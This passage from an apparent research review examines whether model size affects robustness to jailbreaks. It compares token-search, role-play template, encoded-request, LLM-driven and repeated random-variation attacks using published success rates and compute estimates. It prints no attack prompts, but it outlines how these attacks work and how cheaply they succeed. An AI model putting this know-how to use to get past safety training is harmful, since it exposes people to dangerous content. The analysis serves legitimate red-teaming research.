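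In these experiments, a judge inside the attack loop gives the attacker model feedback on each attempt, and a judge afterward determines whether the attack succeeded. A capable judge inside the loop could make a weak attacker look strong, as GPT-4 may have done for Vicuna in TAP. Panfilov and colleagues' scoring limits this effect because it counts an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds. A jailbreak that the judge inside the loop misses still counts, so that judge can affect the result only through the quality of its feedback.

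The same rule somewhat overstates how well weak attackers do, because in practice someone who makes 25 attempts has to recognize which answer worked. An attacker who couldn't tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one would benefit less than a 30 percent success rate suggests.

### Will human red-teaming fade?

Panfilov and colleagues predict from their results that human red-teaming will become less effective as models improve, because human attackers' capability stays roughly fixed. For example, if a human attacker's capability score were 0.90, the formula would predict a success rate of 31 percent against a target scoring 0.90, 11 percent against one scoring 0.95 and 2 percent against one scoring 0.98.

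The step from 0.95 to 0.98 is only three questions in a hundred. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score become large differences in log-odds, so a few mislabeled questions could shift the forecast considerably. The human score is even harder to estimate. A person who would do badly on a test of physics and law may be very good at deception, and a group of people can share what works. People can also use a strong attacker model to write and refine their prompts, so their capability isn't fixed.

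Anthropic's 2022 study is the oldest evidence on the question. Its crowdworkers found larger RLHF models harder to attack by one of two measures. That fits the forecast, but Howe and colleagues point out that the study's three model sizes are too few to establish a clear trend. Most of the crowdworkers were also not experts.

Wallace and colleagues made a much more recent comparison, using scenarios from a late-2025 prompt injection competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents. When asked for a single attack, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red-teamers. It did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red, which was trained for this kind of work, succeeded in far more scenarios than GPT-5.5 or the human red-teamers.

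OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, alongside a varied group of defender models. It rewarded the attacker for valid successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original task. Attacks that broke the rules of the scenario, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach, earned no reward. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. GPT-Red found working attacks against all the earlier GPT-5 models, up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI used it in training GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model against prompt injection so far.

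These results support part of the forecast. People are no longer the best attackers in this setting, and an automated attacker can keep improving while a human team's ability stays about the same. But human testers could find fewer attacks than GPT-Red and still find enough to matter against stronger targets, since an attacker needs only one that works. Prompt injection is also a different problem from jailbreaking. A model might get better at ignoring instructions on a web page without getting better at recognizing a manipulative user.

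GPT-Red also complicates the idea that general capability determines whether an attack succeeds. Self-play trains the attacker and the defender in a specialized skill, and either could improve a great deal without scoring higher on MMLU-Pro. The training used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, so most people could not train such an attacker. Developers therefore probably have the strongest attackers for now, and an outsider with an off-the-shelf model is closer to the setting Panfilov and colleagues tested.

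A direct test of the forecast would give the same skilled people the same requests and the same number of hours against several sizes of one model series, then repeat this with the next generation. It would need to record both the number of successes and the time each took. If people could still break the larger models but needed days instead of minutes, the success rate of human red-teaming over 25 attempts would fall toward zero, even though a patient attacker would still succeed.

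## All three kinds of attack on the same models

The Gemma 3 results for token search and public templates are hard to compare because they come from different studies. A few other studies ran token-optimization, template and LLM-driven attacks on the same models under one protocol.

### HarmBench and its claim about size

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in early 2024 because papers on automated attacks were using at least nine different evaluation setups, and their comparisons rarely overlapped. They ran 18 attack methods from 12 papers against 33 models, 24 with open weights and 9 commercial. Every model answered at temperature 0, and one judge scored all the answers. The judge agreed with human labels 93 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4 using PAIR's instructions. They also fixed the length of the replies because they found that this setting alone could change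 success rates by up to 30 percent.

Besides its 200 standard requests, HarmBench has 100 that come with a passage of context, such as a profile of a voter to whom the model is asked to write a misleading email.

Three details of the attacks affect any comparison of sizes:

- The template attack tries several texts for each request and averages the results.
- PAIR and TAP use Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker model against every target, because commercial attacker models would have cost too much.
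- For transferred GCG, the team optimized strings on four models at once, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna, and then sent the strings to all targets.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that "robustness is independent of model size". Across six model series, four attacks and sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, they found no correlation between robustness and size within a series. Attack success rates were similar within a series but differed greatly between series, so they argued that training data and methods matter far more than size. This contradicted Ganguli and colleagues' earlier finding that larger RLHF models were harder to attack.

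Finding no correlation in a few models does not establish that robustness is "independent" of size, since a modest effect could easily go unnoticed. Size could also have opposite effects on robustness to different attacks, and these could cancel out. HarmBench's published results are detailed enough to check both possibilities.

### From 7 to 13 billion parameters

Six model series in HarmBench include both a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 or 14 billion. They are Llama 2; Vicuna; Qwen; Baichuan 2, from the Chinese company Baichuan; Koala, which Berkeley researchers fine-tuned from the first Llama; and Orca 2, which Microsoft fine-tuned from Llama 2.

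For each series and attack, the effect of the step is the larger model's success rate minus the smaller one's. GCG succeeded on 90.0 percent of the standard requests against Vicuna 7B and 87.0 percent against Vicuna 13B, a change of −3.0 points. Averaging the six changes for GCG gives

(−6.5 − 3.0 + 6.5 + 4.0 + 0.5 + 2.0) / 6 ≈ +0.6

Here are all the changes, in percentage points. A positive number means that the larger model was easier to break.

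| Series | GCG | Transferred GCG | Templates | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | −6.5 | −3.8 | +0.5 | +7.5 | +5.0 |
| Vicuna | −3.0 | −11.9 | −0.6 | −6.5 | +4.1 |
| Baichuan 2 | +6.5 | −5.4 | +5.5 | +28.0 | +6.6 |
| Qwen | +4.0 | −2.4 | +3.1 | −6.5 | −12.5 |
| Koala | +0.5 | +3.2 | +8.2 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| Orca 2 | +2.0 | −19.3 | +2.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mean | +0.6 | −6.6 | +3.2 | +4.9 | +0.2 |

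Only 4 of these 30 changes are larger than the roughly 10 points that chance can produce with 200 requests. The differences between series are much bigger. Among the 13- and 14-billion-parameter models, GCG's success rate ranges from 28 percent on Llama 2 to 87 percent on Vicuna and Baichuan 2. This evidence supports Mazeika and colleagues' claim that the series matters far more than a doubling in size.

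PAIR's mean of +4.9 comes almost entirely from Baichuan 2, and without that series it is +0.3. Baichuan 2's 28-point jump is probably due more to one unlucky result than to size. PAIR succeeded on only 38.0 percent of requests against Baichuan 2 7B, while TAP, which uses the same attacker model and a wider search, succeeded on 64.8 percent. If the smaller model were really so much harder to jailbreak, TAP's success rate should have been low too.

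Transferred GCG fell in five of the six series, but the Llama 2 and Vicuna results aren't true transfer, because the strings were optimized on those models. The other four series give a mean of −6.0, mostly because of Orca 2. Strings optimized on other models succeeded on 82.4 percent of requests against Orca 2 7B, while GCG run directly on that model succeeded on 56.0 percent. The direct search evidently missed many successful strings, so the GCG column partly measures how well the search worked.

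### The same step with contextual requests

The 100 contextual requests are a second test of the same twelve models, and two of the five means change sign on them.

| Mean change from 7B to 13B or 14B | GCG | Transferred GCG | Templates | PAIR | TAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard requests | +0.6 | −6.6 | +3.2 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| Contextual requests | +3.1 | +3.5 | +3.6 | −5.5 | +0.5 |

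On the standard requests, transferred GCG seemed to work less well on larger models, while PAIR seemed to work better. Both trends reversed on the contextual requests, so neither looks like a real effect of size.

Template attacks show the most consistent pattern across model sizes. They worked slightly better on the larger model in five of the six series on both sets of requests, with Vicuna the exception both times. This fits the idea that larger models are better at following a template's instructions. But the difference is only 3 or 4 points, and the two sets aren't independent tests, because a quirk of one model would show up in both. Even if size made no difference, five or more of the six series would move in the same direction about 22 percent of the time.

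### Up to 70 billion parameters

Doubling a model's size is a small step compared with the range of sizes that people use. Only Qwen and Llama 2 have a third, much larger model in HarmBench. The success rates below are percentages of the standard requests, listed from the smallest model to the largest.

| Attack | Qwen (7B, 14B, 72B) | Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 7.0, 9.5, 8.5 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.0 |
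| GCG | 79.5, 83.5, not run | 34.5, 28.0, 36.0 |
| Transferred GCG | 48.4, 46.0, 36.6 | 16.8, 13.0, 15.2 |
| Templates | 28.4, 31.5, 42.2 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.0 |
| PAIR | 58.0, 51.5, 54.5 | 7.5, 15.0, 7.5 |
| TAP | 69.5, 57.0, 59.0 | 5.5, 10.5, 8.0 |

As the Qwen models grew, role-play templates succeeded more often, while the success rate of direct requests stayed near 8 percent. The templates' 14-point rise from 7 to 72 billion parameters is probably too large to be sampling error. Their success rate also rose on the contextual requests, from 40.2 to 47.9 to 51.9 percent.

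AutoDAN, the automated method that evolves templates, showed the opposite trend. Its success rate on the standard requests was 62.5 percent at 7 billion parameters, 64.5 percent at 14 billion and 31.5 percent at 72 billion. If Qwen 72B were simply more susceptible to role-play, both attacks should have worked better on it.

Llama 2 shows no trend with any of these attacks, and its template results are too close to zero to reveal one. It is the only series with a direct GCG result at about 70 billion parameters. That success rate, 36.0 percent, differs from the one at 7 billion by no more than chance could explain, so a tenfold increase in size gave Llama 2 no visible protection against GCG. Whether the same is true of Qwen is unknown, because HarmBench has no direct GCG result for the 72-billion-parameter model. The fall in transferred GCG's success rate doesn't settle this, since the strings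 came from models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and the largest Qwen may just resemble them least.

The LLM-driven attack PAIR became less successful against larger Qwen models but more successful against larger Llama 2 models. On the contextual requests, its success rate fell from 80 to 71 to 56 percent as the Qwen models grew, and rose from 19 to 21 to 36 percent as the Llama 2 models grew, with the same attacker model and the same requests. Testing only one series would therefore have given a misleading picture of how size affects robustness to PAIR.

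Comparing two or three model sizes can establish little about how size affects robustness. Two models nearly always differ. Even if size had no effect, three models would line up in a perfect rising or falling order one time in three, four models one time in twelve, and five models one time in sixty. So a series needs at least five sizes before a perfect ordering alone is significant at the usual 5 percent level. More requests wouldn't solve this, because they reduce the error in each model's success rate but don't remove quirks from its training.

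The fixed attacker model limits the conclusions about PAIR and TAP in a different way. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success drops quickly only once the target becomes more capable than the attacker. Mixtral 8x7B, the attacker in HarmBench, was probably more capable than most of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter targets, so HarmBench may have compared sizes mainly before that drop begins. If so, its results are compatible with a size effect that appears only when targets are more capable than their attackers.

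### EasyJailbreak's two series

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different protocol in *EasyJailbreak*. They ran 11 attacks on ten models using AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The models included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna. In both series, the larger version was slightly easier to break on average, and the researchers concluded that larger models aren't necessarily more secure.

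| Attack | Llama 2, 7B → 13B | Vicuna, 7B → 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 46% → 46% | 94% → 94% |
| PAIR | 27% → 13% | 99% → 95% |
| DeepInception (story template) | 8% → 0% | 29% → 17% |
| Cipher (encoded requests) | 61% → 90% | 28% → 76% |
| ReNeLLM (automated rewriting) | 31% → 69% | 77% → 87% |
| Mean of all 11 attacks | 31% → 37% | 77% → 83% |

Much of the rise in the means comes from Cipher, which puts requests into codes such as Morse. Leaving it out cuts the rise from 5.4 to 3.0 points for Llama 2 and from 6.3 to 2.1 for Vicuna. The larger models probably decoded the requests more reliably, as GPT-4 did with Base64 in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The rise therefore depends on which attacks the researchers chose. More encoded attacks would have made it larger, and more story templates would have made it smaller.

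GCG's success rate didn't change in either series, which agrees with HarmBench's mean change of less than a point. PAIR's success rate against Llama 2, however, fell from 27 to 13 percent here but rose from 7.5 to 15.0 percent in HarmBench on the same pair of models, so a difference in protocol was enough to reverse the apparent effect of size.

The conclusion is based on two closely related pairs of models at 7 and 13 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues planned to test it on larger models such as Llama 2 70B.

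### What the Safetywashing correlations mean

Researchers can rank many models by capability and check whether the more capable ones are more robust, rather than comparing sizes within a series. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this to find out which safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combines results from 12 benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense. The score is the first principal component of the results, which is the weighted sum that varies most between models, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between chat models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from 1 (the same order)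 to −1 (the opposite order).

| HarmBench attack, transferred | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-written templates | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| TAP | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| GCG | −0.284 | −0.092 |

Before calculating the correlations, Ren and colleagues converted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. According to a footnote, for example, they recalculated attack success as the proportion of failed attacks. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models resisted a smaller share of attacks. The same convention applies to their results for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Those correlations are between −0.81 and −0.88 because more capable models know more, and the conversion turns more knowledge into a lower safety score.

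Under the stated convention, Ren and colleagues found that attack success rose with capability. Panfilov and colleagues misread this as a negative correlation and describe their own finding, that more capable targets are harder to break, as consistent with it. The two studies' results are in fact opposite, though the mistake doesn't affect Panfilov and colleagues' own measurements.

The difference in attacks may partly explain the disagreement. Ren and colleagues used prompts prepared in advance and sent them unchanged to every model. HarmBench's transferred TAP prompts, for example, came from a search against GPT-4. Once the search has finished, such a prompt behaves like a template, and a more capable target may be more likely to understand it. Panfilov and colleagues let the attacker model adapt to each target. They also gave every target the Llama 2 system prompt, a set of safety instructions,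 so that all started from a similar baseline.

The correlations are also weak evidence on their own. Ren and colleagues classed anything under 0.4 as low. If all 26 models contributed, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.39 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and only the TAP correlation is that large. Training compute is closer to a measure of size and was available for 21 models, but none of the correlations with it would be significant.

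Developers' choices may also explain some of the pattern. Llama 2 7B Chat had one of the lower capability scores and is among the most robust models in HarmBench. Mixtral 8x22B has the highest capability score in a sample of the models that Ren and colleagues list, and Mazeika and colleagues report that smaller models in the same family had no specific safety training. A few models like these could produce a negative correlation between capability and robustness even if capability had no effect.

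### Rankings from 2025 and 2026

More recent comparisons of many models also have conflicting results on whether larger models are safer. In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 49 models with 19 attacks, including GCG, templates and PAIR. Within a generation, larger models tended to be safer, but some newer models were less safe than older ones (Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5). The team concluded that scaling models up doesn't make them safe without deliberate work on safety.

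Shen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to write the attack prompts for every target. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but such a small attacker model may exaggerate the advantage of large targets. The team must also have used transferred GCG strings on the commercial models. The finding about size averages over attacks, so it doesn't show whether templates and token searches followed the same trend.

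*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) is a smaller study, comparing seven models. It reports a Spearman correlation of −0.64 between parameter count and attack success, meaning that larger models tended to be safer. With only seven models, a correlation this strong could easily be chance (p = 0.12), and attack success doesn't follow size closely. Attacks succeeded 62.0 percent of the time against Mistral 7B but only 30.8 percent against Llama 3.2 3B, which has less than half as many parameters.

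### Four sizes of Qwen3

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) contains the best recent test of all three kinds of attack on one series of models. Wang, He and colleagues ran 12 test methods, including direct requests, on 59 models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, and on two larger models for comparison. One of the larger models, Qwen3 14B, extends a series that also includes models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The requests were 70 harmful questions, and HarmBench's classifier judged the responses.

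| Attack on Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 35.7% | 24.3% | 22.9% | 20.0% |
| GCG | 51.4% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Templates | 17.4% | 36.0% | 26.6% | 21.1% |
| PAIR | 78.6% | 84.3% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Long template plus random token search | 41.4% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 95.7% |

Larger models were better at refusing direct requests. Templates worked better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on smaller or larger ones, as expected from the trade-off between understanding and refusing. The last attack, from Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines an elaborate template with a search for a string of tokens. Its success rate more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

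GCG also did worst against the smallest model. A very small model may produce nonsense after an optimized string, which the judge counts as a failed attack. Above 1.7 billion parameters, GCG's success rate fell by 7 points and PAIR's by 11. With only 70 questions, chance can produce gaps of about 17 points when success rates are near 50%, so either decline could be due to chance.

PAIR's high success rate against Qwen3 14B is still informative because the capability-gap formula predicts a low one. The attacker model, Vicuna 13B from 2023, is almost certainly much less capable than the target. However, the attacker had help from a stronger model, as in TAP's attack on GPT-4o. Here, GPT-4o scored the target's answers during the attack.

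*Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its attack, which bundles a harmful task with harmless ones, succeeded on 99, 96 and 97 percent of requests, respectively. The paper concludes that training after pretraining seems to matter more than size in this range. The lack of a trend is weak evidence for this because all three success rates are close to 100 percent.

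### Size with little safety training

Other series in the study by Wang and colleagues gave quite different results from Qwen3. Hugging Face's SmolLM series has models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and all three kinds of attack worked better on the larger models. The success rate rose from 40.0 to 62.9 to 68.6 percent for GCG, from 40.6 to 64.9 to 71.7 percent for templates, and from 55.7 to 70.0 to 82.9 percent for PAIR.

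The success rate of direct requests also rose, from 48.6 to 68.6 to 71.4 percent. The models were answering most harmful questions without any attack, so the rise under attack probably reflects a growing ability to answer more than a growing weakness to jailbreaks. With only the GCG or PAIR results, a researcher would have attributed the rise to the attacks.

Across all 59 small models, the correlation between size and average attack success was only +0.11, which is not significantly different from zero. The correlation was +0.44 for AutoDAN and +0.50 for the long template with a token search, and both remained significant after the team corrected for testing many attacks and factors. Wang and colleagues attribute these two results to larger models understanding elaborate prompts better. To check this, they measured how relevant the models' answers were to the harmful request. The models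 that seemed most resistant to complex attacks also gave the least relevant answers, so a lot of their apparent robustness came from failing to understand the prompts.

This correlation mixes models from many developers, but the study also has a pair from the StableLM 2 series that separates plain refusals from robustness under attack. The 1.6-billion-parameter chat model answered 75.7 percent of direct requests and the 12-billion-parameter one only 18.6 percent. Under attack, most of that advantage disappeared:

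| Attack on StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6B | 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 75.7% | 18.6% |
| GCG | 68.6% | 58.6% |
| Templates | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| PAIR | 84.3% | 75.7% |

The larger model had learned to refuse harmful questions asked plainly, but each kind of attack still succeeded against it more than half the time.

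## The cost of breaking a larger model

GCG, templates and PAIR take very different amounts of compute to run, and those amounts grow at different rates as the target model gets larger. If robustness is measured by the budget an attacker needs, a larger model could be safer simply because attacking it takes more compute.

### Counting the computation

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compare attacks by the number of arithmetic operations needed to find a jailbreak. They estimate the cost of running a model as

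operations ≈ 2 × tokens processed × parameters

where the tokens include both the prompt and the reply. A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs twice as much as this forward pass. The total covers every model that the attack runs, so an LLM-driven attack also pays for the attacker model and for the judge inside the loop.

In the TAP paper, Mehrotra and colleagues report that attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat took a mean of 256,000 queries per request for GCG, 60.0 for PAIR and 66.4 for TAP. Converting these counts into operations here assumes that a GCG query has 100 tokens, since the search only scores the short opening of a reply, and that any other query has 400, including a 150-token reply. It also assumes that the attacker model, Vicuna 13B, processes 2,000 tokens for each prompt it writes, because it rereads its instructions and earlier attempts.

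One GCG query to a 7-billion-parameter target then takes 2 × 100 × 7 × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10¹² operations, and the whole search takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷. The gradients add less than 1 percent because GCG computes them only once per step. The table uses the same query counts for a 70-billion-parameter target.

| Attack | Queries to target | Running a 7B target | Running a 70B target | Running the attacker model |
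| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GCG | 256,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | none |
| PAIR | 60 | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| TAP | 66.4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | at least 3.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| One template | 1 | 5.6 × 10¹² | 5.6 × 10¹³ | none |

The table's query count understates how much TAP uses its attacker model, because it leaves out the prompts TAP discards before they reach the target.

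GCG's computation rises tenfold, in proportion to the target's size. PAIR's total less than doubles, from 3.5 × 10¹⁵ to 6.5 × 10¹⁵, because the attacker model accounts for about nine tenths of the computation when the target has 7 billion parameters. Both LLM-driven attacks also used GPT-4 as the judge. The table leaves out the judge's computation because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but including it would make the total depend even less on the target.

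This assumes that the same attacker model works equally well on the larger target. According to Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap results, it usually won't, and keeping the same success rate requires a better attacker model. If that meant going from 13 to 130 billion parameters, the attacker model's computation would also rise tenfold, and PAIR's total computation would grow as fast as GCG's. PAIR would still need about a hundredth of GCG's computation.

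### Who pays, and for what

An attacker doesn't always have to run the target model on their own hardware. Chao and colleagues measured PAIR with Mixtral as the attacker model and Vicuna as the target. PAIR found a jailbreak in 34 seconds on average. It used only 366 MB of CPU memory because the models ran on other people's machines, and the queries cost about three cents. GCG took 1.8 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU and used 72 GB of its memory.

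GCG's memory needs grow with the size of the target model, since the attacker has to load all of it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model need 140 GB, and an A100 GPU has at most 80 GB. Some attackers therefore can't run GCG on a large model, however few steps it would take. PAIR's memory use doesn't grow with the target, and its query fees depend on the provider's prices, which need not rise with the parameter count.

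The table also shows the effort per attempt, which can be far less than the effort per success. PAIR used its entire budget of 60 queries on each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 and succeeded on none. TAP succeeded on two, or about 1,700 queries per success, compared with only about 17 against GPT-4o, a much more capable model. With the attacker model included, a TAP success against Llama 2 takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations and a GCG success about 7 × 10¹⁷. The gap between the two attacks shrinks from a hundredfold to about sevenfold, although TAP's average rests on only two successes.

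In Boreiko and colleagues' tests on 300 HarmBench requests, GCG succeeded 36 percent of the time against Llama 2 7B and 28 percent against Llama 2 13B. If the searches ran equally long, each success took about 2.4 times as much computation on the larger model, which has 1.9 times as many parameters. The attack that combines a long template with a random token search succeeded more often on the larger model, 96 percent of the time compared with 82 percent on the smaller one. Under the same assumption, each of its successes took only about 1.6 times as much computation on the larger model.

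### Templates that look free

By this measure, a template takes almost no compute, because the target processes one prompt and writes one answer, and the attacker does no search. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero operations.

They consider this misleading because the zero leaves out the work of finding the template. Part of the work behind automated attacks that start from prepared text, such as AutoDAN, is left out in the same way. Their second reason is that developers are likely to patch newer models against ready-made texts, which makes the attack short-lived.

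The hidden computation used to find a template matters less when it is spread over many requests. If finding a template took 10¹⁷ operations and it works on 1,000 requests, that is 10¹⁴ operations per request, already fewer than PAIR uses. When thousands of people copy a template from a website, the search adds almost nothing to each request, so the attack does take little computation for as long as the template works.

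How long a template keeps working varies. HarmBench's templates nearly stopped working between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which supports the argument about patching, but Shukla and colleagues still found templates in a public collection that worked on gpt-oss-20b. A template attack on a well-defended model would realistically require such a search. Under the assumptions above, trying 70 templates on one request would take only about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations at 7 billion parameters and 4 × 10¹⁵ at 70 billion.

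### Forty models and no survivors

Researchers recently measured the effort needed to break a model directly, by running a token-optimization attack on 40 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and no limit on the number of search rounds. The attack eventually succeeded on every request against every model, so the models differed only in the number of rounds required. The average was 13.68 rounds, and 36 of the 40 models had a mean below 30.

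| Series | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Mean rounds to a jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 1.95, 3.21, 4.21, 8.03, 17.36, 55.61 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 2.24, 4.58, 10.13, 7.92, 8.55, 11.28 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 3.62, 7.15, 19.88, 15.59 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3, 8, 30 | 12.92, 13.78, 19.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 7, 14, 32 | 2.05, 24.12, 6.14 |

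In Qwen2.5, effort rises with each increase in model size. If size had no effect, the chance of this ordering across the six models would be 1 in 720. Howe and colleagues also found that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted GCG better. Each round also takes more computation on a larger model, so the 32-billion-parameter version took roughly 1,800 times as much computation to break as the smallest, assuming equally long rounds.

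Other series show no such steady rise. Qwen3 levels off above 4 billion parameters, and its 32B model took only a fifth as many rounds as Qwen2.5 32B. The hardest target was GPT-OSS-20B, at 64.96 rounds, followed by Qwen2.5 32B and then Gemma 7B, at 55.35.

Training can change the effort without any change in size. Xiaomi's MiMo 7B averaged 5.33 rounds in its base version and 16.90 after reinforcement learning, about three times as many. That is a bigger increase than Qwen2.5 showed between 3 and 7 billion parameters. The means exaggerate the difference for a typical request, because the medians were only one and two rounds. Much of the gap comes from a few requests that took many rounds, including one that took 926 on the reinforcement-trained model.

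Running each attack until it succeeds also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the judge checks one reply per round and wrongly marks 1 percent of failed attempts as successes. After 55 rounds, the chance of at least one false success would be about 42 percent. The 100 percent success rates are therefore least certain for the models that took the most rounds to break.

### Repeated attempts

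An attacker can also keep repeating a request until the model complies. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly altered copies of each request, with changes such as odd capitalization, and counted a success if any copy worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With 100 altered copies per request the success rate was 41 percent, and with 10,000 it was 78 percent. The team checked the flagged answers by hand, which limits false successes.

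For most models, the success rate followed a power law in the number of attempts N:

−log(ASR) ≈ a·N^(−b)

The two Claude figures give an exponent b of about 0.28, which predicts a success rate of about 62 percent at 1,000 attempts. The exponent was similar for many models, but the starting level a varied a lot. Hughes and colleagues forecast the final rates from the first 1,000 attempts with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

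A power law is surprising because repeated attempts at a single request should work much faster. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that this holds for each request separately. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because a small number of them have an extremely low p and keep failing long after the rest have succeeded.

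Suppose half of the requests to a model succeed on 10 percent of attempts and the other half on 0.01 percent, for an average of about 5 percent. After 100 attempts at each request, nearly all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half will have succeeded, for a total of about 50 percent. If every request had a 5 percent chance per attempt, the total would be 99 percent. Llama 3 8B was closer to the uniform case in the Best-of-N experiments. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

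A similar mixture of easy and hard requests may explain why LLM-driven attacks get most of their successes early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), TAP's first step produced 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against Fable 5.1. By the third step, further computation produced few additional successes. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, was PAP, which never revises its prompt and used the least computation.

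### Does the power law hold?

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns the explanation into a forecasting method. The method assumes that the requests' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts then falls roughly as N^(−α), where a larger α means that extra attempts help the attacker more. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

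Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that no fixed exponent exists. In tests on Qwen2.5 with up to 10,000 attempts, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred and never settled. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one in which the logarithm of each request's success probability is roughly normal. Fitted on 100 attempts, this version predicted the share of surviving requests at much larger budgets to within a factor of about 1.2. Feng and colleagues' version was off by a factor of about 1.7 on the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 2 on the 7-billion-parameter one.

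Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli attributes that change to the finite set of requests. Once an attacker has made enough attempts to break nearly all of them, the curve depends on the hardest request left, and for any one request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The analysis covers only independent random variations, so it doesn't apply to GCG or PAIR, which use the results of earlier attempts.

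Whichever curve is right, whether two model sizes look different can depend on the number of attempts. The table shows this with Biroli's fitted values for the two Qwen2.5 chat models. The spread is the standard deviation of the log success probability across requests, and the last three columns are calculated from the fit.

| Model | Median request's chance per attempt | Spread | Success after 1 attempt | After 100 | After 10,000 |
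| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 4.6% | 0.55 | 5% | 97% | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.2% | 1.76 | 5% | 63% | over 99% |

The models look equally robust after one attempt or 10,000, but the larger one is much more robust at 100. Requests vary more in difficulty on the larger model, so a few easy ones raise its attack success rate at the start and many hard ones keep it low later.

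The exact figures in this table are less reliable than its pattern. Biroli set the random noise level separately for each model so that the median request would succeed 1 to 5 percent of the time, and the larger model received less noise. A smaller run on the 3-billion-parameter model at the larger model's noise level implies about 90 percent success after 100 attempts instead of 97, which leaves a smaller gap. The judge also flagged too many answers as harmful. In a human audit of the smaller model's flagged answers, only 14 percent were harmful.

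Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, random alterations did worse than a competing method at one attempt but better by the fifteenth. The ranking of two model sizes under one attack can also reverse. Suppose a small model complies with 50 percent of requests after 100 attempts with α = 0.2, and a large one with 40 percent with α = 0.5. At 10,000 attempts, their formula gives 80 percent for the small model and 94 percent for the large one. A comparison at a single number of attempts would show only one of these two rankings.

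## Safety training and the size effect

Reinforcement learning alone made Xiaomi's MiMo 7B about three times as hard to jailbreak at the same size. Training may also explain why larger models sometimes look more robust. Developers may give their larger models more or newer safety training than their smaller ones, in which case size itself would make no difference. Or larger models may learn more from the same training, in which case size would help, but only in models that have had the training.

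### What unequal training and better learning predict

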